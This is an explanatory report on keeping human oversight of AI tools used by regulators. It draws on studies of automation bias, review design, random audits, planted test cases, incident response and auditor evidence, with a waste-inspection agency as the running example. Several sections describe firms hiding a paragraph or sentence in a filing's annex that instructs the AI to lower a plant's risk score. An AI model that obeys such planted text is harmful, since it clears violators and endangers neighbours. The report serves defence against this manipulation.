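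In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers 45 difficult questions about US food benefits. Some worked alone and others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers set between 53% and 100%. Caseworkers who worked alone got 49% right, and those with the most accurate chatbots got about 76%. But a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on the easier questions, which unaided caseworkers most often got right. A tool can therefore improve officials' average accuracy and still make them less accurate on the cases where somebody has manipulated it.

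Training does not eliminate this problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors who could consult error-free advice from ChatGPT-4o scored 84.9% on six cases. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the six scored 73.3%.

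Reviewers may also be slow to correct false alarms. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of schoolwork marked 5 out of 10 and attributed the mark to either a colleague or an AI. The page showed which answers were right, so the teachers could work out the fair mark, which was 8 in some versions and 2 in others. When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were about 22% further from the fair mark if they thought an AI had given it. When the 5 was too lenient, the attribution made no clear difference. Inspectors may behave differently from teachers, but if they also defer more to software when it is harsh, they could leave false alarms against honest plants uncorrected.

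Experienced people are somewhat less likely to be misled by an AI's wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms using suggestions they thought came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. A regulator's tool that is usually right would build trust in the same way.

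A general warning may not be enough either. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues told some of the 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in their study that their AI took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These professionals followed its advice as often as others followed a fair AI's. Participants later asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

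Officials can also trust a tool too little. The caseworkers whom Gosciak and colleagues studied got only 65% of hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, however, reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child-protection referrals in which supervisors who saw a risk score directed more help to the children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

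None of these experiments involved an opponent. A firm that tests manipulations on a stand-in model can choose the one whose result looks most plausible, so officials may catch fewer manipulated cases than the experiments suggest.

### What makes human review real

Karanicolas considers a "human in the loop" an unsatisfactory safeguard because people tend to defer to automated recommendations, and many enforcement decisions have no single right answer to compare a recommendation with. He adds that a review thorough enough to matter may take as much time as deciding without AI. In that case, he suggests, it may be better to ban AI from some sensitive enforcement roles, except as a research tool for staff.

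His point about hours is strongest where officials must review every case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Los Angeles court where attorneys spend about four minutes on each debt case, each of which has a file of around 55 pages and more than a dozen requirements to verify. Research assistants who checked such cases against detailed guidelines took 14 minutes per case. At that pace, the waste agency would need about 2,300 hours to review 10,000 reports but only 117 hours to review the 500 flagged ones. It has time to review flagged reports properly, as long as it has another way to check the rest.

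Officials need enough time to review the tool's output, and correcting it should take no more work than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If accepting a score takes one click and overruling it requires a two-page form, officials will make too few corrections.

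Officials also need to see the original filing and outside records, preferably before they see the score. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before seeing it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants gave their own answer first. Members of the public then switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy in 3.9%. These low figures may partly reflect the task, so they don't show how much answering first helped.

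Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when they make the AI's answer easy to check. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that cites the passage in the court file behind each recommendation. In their experiment with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested another design with 450 people who reported illegal posts. When the AI was wrong, people chose the right legal category more often if they saw arguments for and against several categories than if they saw a single recommendation. People were faster with the single recommendation when it was right, so the agency could reserve the slower design for cases near the inspection threshold.

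Working on some cases without the tool keeps officials able to judge its output. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), of the bank Santander's AI lab, propose testing reviewers before automation begins, then giving them regular practice cases and recertifying them. They present this as a research agenda rather than a proven system. The waste agency could have each official assess ten reports a month without seeing the tool's score.

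The power to overrule a tool does little good if officials expect to be blamed for using it. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, studied 86 caseworkers at Swiss job centres who saw predictions of how long some of their clients would stay unemployed. The predictions were supposed to direct help to people at risk of long unemployment, but caseworkers met more often with people who had good prospects. Arni and Körtner think the caseworkers were avoiding blame, because a poor result after a favourable prediction looks like the caseworker's fault. An inspector may also hesitate to visit a plant that the tool rates as safe, in case she finds nothing.

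But inspectors can overrule an algorithm too often. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a preliminary paper by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022), found that inspectors in one department overrode algorithms that predicted better than they did, without improving the decisions. The agency should ask for a one-sentence reason for each override, check later which overrides were right, and not penalise an inspector for making a reasonable visit and finding nothing.

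### Random audits of cleared cases

Reviewing only flagged cases can't find a violator that the tool has cleared. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the effect of also checking unflagged cases in a US food-benefit programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the simulation's target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it when ordinary review was added.

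A random audit, in which inspectors fully check a random sample of cleared cases, also shows how often the tool wrongly clears cases. If 1% of cleared cases are wrong, the chance that an audit of 300 finds none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the audit finds no errors, the agency can therefore say with about 95% confidence that at most about 1% of cleared cases are wrong. For other sample sizes, the upper bound when no errors are found is roughly three divided by the number of cases checked.

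This assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they audit. If they recognise only 80%, finding no violations in 300 audits supports an upper bound of about 1.2%.

If the tool clears 9,500 of 10,000 reports, even a 1% bound allows up to 95 missed violators. In the earlier screening example, manipulation raised the number of missed violators from 20 to about 42. On average, 300 random audits would find 0.6 of them before the manipulation and 1.3 after it, a difference that chance could easily hide. Random audits can expose a badly broken tool within a year, but they are too slow to detect most new tricks.

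Random audits are even weaker against rare disasters. Suppose one of the 9,500 cleared plants stores a chemical that could kill people in the next town. A year's 300 audits have a 3% chance of including that plant, so the average wait for an audit would be about 32 years. The agency should list the sites where a single failure would be catastrophic and inspect all of them, whatever their scores. It should draw up the list from licences and suppliers' delivery records, so that a plant can't escape inspection by filing a false report.

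For the other plants, the agency can audit more heavily where it expects mistakes, for example one in ten newly registered plants and one in 50 established ones. It must still choose plants at random within each group. To estimate the total number of violators, it counts each violator found among the new plants as ten and each one found among the established plants as 50.

The Los Angeles court study includes an audit of this kind, though of decisions made by people. Worledge and colleagues checked 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the debt collector and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment. That is only seven or eight cases, so the true share could plausibly be from 2% to 8%. Three research assistants assessed each case independently, and the majority view counted. A regulator should do the same for difficult cases, because its auditors will sometimes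 disagree too. It should also audit some decisions that officials made without the tool, so that it can compare the tool's error rate with theirs.

### Planted cases, outside records and clusters

Airport X-ray systems sometimes add a fake weapon to the image of a real bag to see whether the screener reacts. The waste agency can similarly put invented reports with known violations into its live queue. A small team outside the inspection unit should keep the list of fakes, withdraw each one before anyone schedules a visit, and exclude them all from the training data.

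Planted cases can test the officials as well as the tool. To test officials, the team attaches a deliberately wrong score to a report and records whether anyone corrects it. If officials correct 35 out of 50, the true correction rate is probably between 56% and 81%. The team should include scores that are too low and scores that are too high, since Goulas and colleagues found that teachers treated harsh and lenient errors differently. The main limitation is that planted cases cover only tricks the agency already knows.

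Outside records can reveal tricks the agency doesn't know about. When an accident, a tip or a disposal record exposes a violator that the tool had cleared, staff should find out why it passed. Two independent sources also give a rough estimate of how many violators nobody has found. Suppose tips expose 10 wrongly cleared plants and disposal records expose 12, with six plants on both lists. The disposal records included six of the 10 plants known from tips, or 60%. If the 12 plants in the disposal records are also 60% of all wrongly cleared plants, there are about 20. The agency knows of 16, so about four remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if the worst plants tend to appear in both sources.

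The agency can also look for clusters of reports just below a threshold. Suppose that near a 20-tonne limit on waste, about 60 plants usually fall into each one-tonne band of reported waste, but 140 report between 19 and 20 tonnes and only 20 report between 20 and 21. A count of 60 would usually vary by about eight by chance, so firms are almost certainly responding to the limit. Some may have turned down an order to stay under it, which is legal, and others may have changed their figures. Disposal records can help tell them apart. This method won't detect a plant that produces 50 tonnes and reports 5, because its report is far from the limit.

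### What to do after finding an attack

Suppose an inspector finds leaking drums at a plant that the tool had cleared. Her colleagues discover that a paragraph in the plant's annex lowered its score. The agency should then take these steps:

1. **Preserve the records.** Before anyone restarts or changes the system, staff copy the filing, the model version, its instructions and the logs. An outside body keeps a hash of the copy. Nobody who might have helped the plant should do the copying.
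2. **Switch to a fallback process.** The agency may not have to shut down the whole tool. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose moving in stages from closer monitoring to reduced authority, isolation and shutdown. Here, officials could read every report with a similar annex. If they can't identify those reports reliably, the fallback model should take over.
3. **Find the affected decisions.** The search should start from the date the weakness appeared, which may be long before anyone noticed it. If 640 reports contain a similar paragraph, staff can score each one with and without it. Perhaps the result changes for 90, and those come first.
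4. **Reopen them.** A wrongly cleared plant usually needs only an inspection. Withdrawing a permit or reopening a closed case may require a legal power that the agency should obtain in advance. Inspectors should visit the most dangerous sites first, and the agency should suspend any penalty that rested on a false alarm.
5. **Notify people.** Neighbours need to hear about a dangerous leak at once, and firms that the agency wrongly penalised should hear soon after. Suspected firms can wait until inspectors have secured the evidence. The supplier and other authorities that use the same model also need a warning, preferably through a confidential channel.
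6. **Repair the tool and its data.** Besides fixing the weakness, staff should correct the records of the wrongly cleared plants, or the next model will learn from them that such plants are safe.
7. **Retest before returning to normal.** Once the repair has passed the same independent retest as a red-team finding, the agency brings the tool back for some of the reports and doubles the random audits for a few months.

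An agency may be tempted to skip most of these steps because, as Karanicolas points out, appeals can last for years, and admitting that a tool is unfit can weaken the agency's position in every pending case. Putting off the admission only makes it harder. One remedy is to let an official who isn't defending those cases decide whether to withdraw the tool.

The agency should rehearse the first three steps once a year with an invented attack. If staff take six weeks to list the affected decisions, the agency probably needs to improve its logs.

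### Fairness to the accused

A suspicious filing doesn't prove that the firm did anything wrong, because hidden text can come from accessibility features or an old template. If software flagged 200 reports for hidden text and only 10 of them contained an attempt to influence the tool, an agency that accused all 200 firms would be wrong 95% of the time.

A sentence that tells an AI to give the plant a low score is unlikely to have come from a template, but its wording doesn't show whether the plant, a consultant or a rival inserted it. Earlier versions of the file and other filings from the same consultant can help trace its source.

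The agency can correct a result without proving intent, but it shouldn't punish anyone without that proof. If it finds the hidden sentence, it can remove the sentence, score the report again, and inspect the plant if the new score justifies a visit. Before it fines, suspends or publicly accuses the firm, it should have evidence that the firm knew about the sentence and meant to mislead the agency, since a fine large enough to deter gaming could also ruin an innocent firm.

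Rivals can also exploit a careless agency by filing false complaints. Thirty of them under different names might raise a plant's score above the threshold. The agency should record who supplied each document and score the plant again without any disputed ones. If the new score is below the threshold, officials should verify the complaints before using them against the plant.

Before imposing a penalty, the agency should give the firm the original file, the suspect passage and a record of what the tool did with it. The firm needs time to reply and to have its own expert examine the file. If the agency can't reveal a detection method, an independent expert can check it confidentially, but the penalty should then rest on evidence the firm can see. The person who decides should not have run the tool or the investigation, and should read the firm's reply before seeing any score.

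Karanicolas suggests that a successful appeal, or a certain number of them, could trigger a fresh assessment of the tool's risks. A lack of appeals is weak evidence that the tool's decisions are right, because many people never contest a decision. In the Los Angeles court, only 6% of defendants in debt cases respond. The agency's random audits should therefore also include uncontested decisions, especially those against small firms that can't afford a lawyer.

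### What an auditor should demand

An auditor should not accept a supplier's certificate or a demonstration as proof that the tool is secure. de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues want every control to leave a record, so that whether an institution governs its AI becomes "an evidence question, not a trust question". For the waste agency's tool, the auditor should ask for the following:

| Evidence | Warning sign |
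|---|---|
| A current threat model that identifies the cases no human reads | It covers hackers but not the firms that file reports |
| Catch rates with and without manipulation, with the number of test cases | One accuracy figure, or tests of an older version |
| Results of random audits of cleared cases | Inspectors audited only flagged cases or saw the score first |
| Inspection records for every potentially catastrophic site | A low score can remove a site from the list |
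| The share of planted wrong scores that officials corrected, and their time per case | Officials nearly always agree with the tool, and nobody has tested them |
| A log of changes to the model, data and thresholds, with a copy outside the agency | One person can make and approve a change |
| A list of what each model and account can reach | The model that reads filings can open other firms' records |
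| Red-team findings, outside reports and retests, with repair deadlines | The agency has never found a serious flaw |
| Records of fallback and incident drills | Staff can't list the decisions that a flaw affected |
| Appeals, reversals and the changes that followed | The agency corrects single cases but never looks for similar ones |

The auditor should then test some of this evidence herself. She can pick 60 past decisions at random and ask staff to reconstruct each one from the original filing, the model version, the score and the official's reasons. If they can reconstruct all 60, the share of past decisions they can't reconstruct is probably below 5%. She should also plant a few manipulated reports without telling the staff who run the tool.

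The auditor should withhold approval if evidence about either cleared cases or manipulated filings is missing, however good the other records are. Any approval should name the tool's version and task, and should lapse when the agency changes the model or uses the tool for a new kind of decision.
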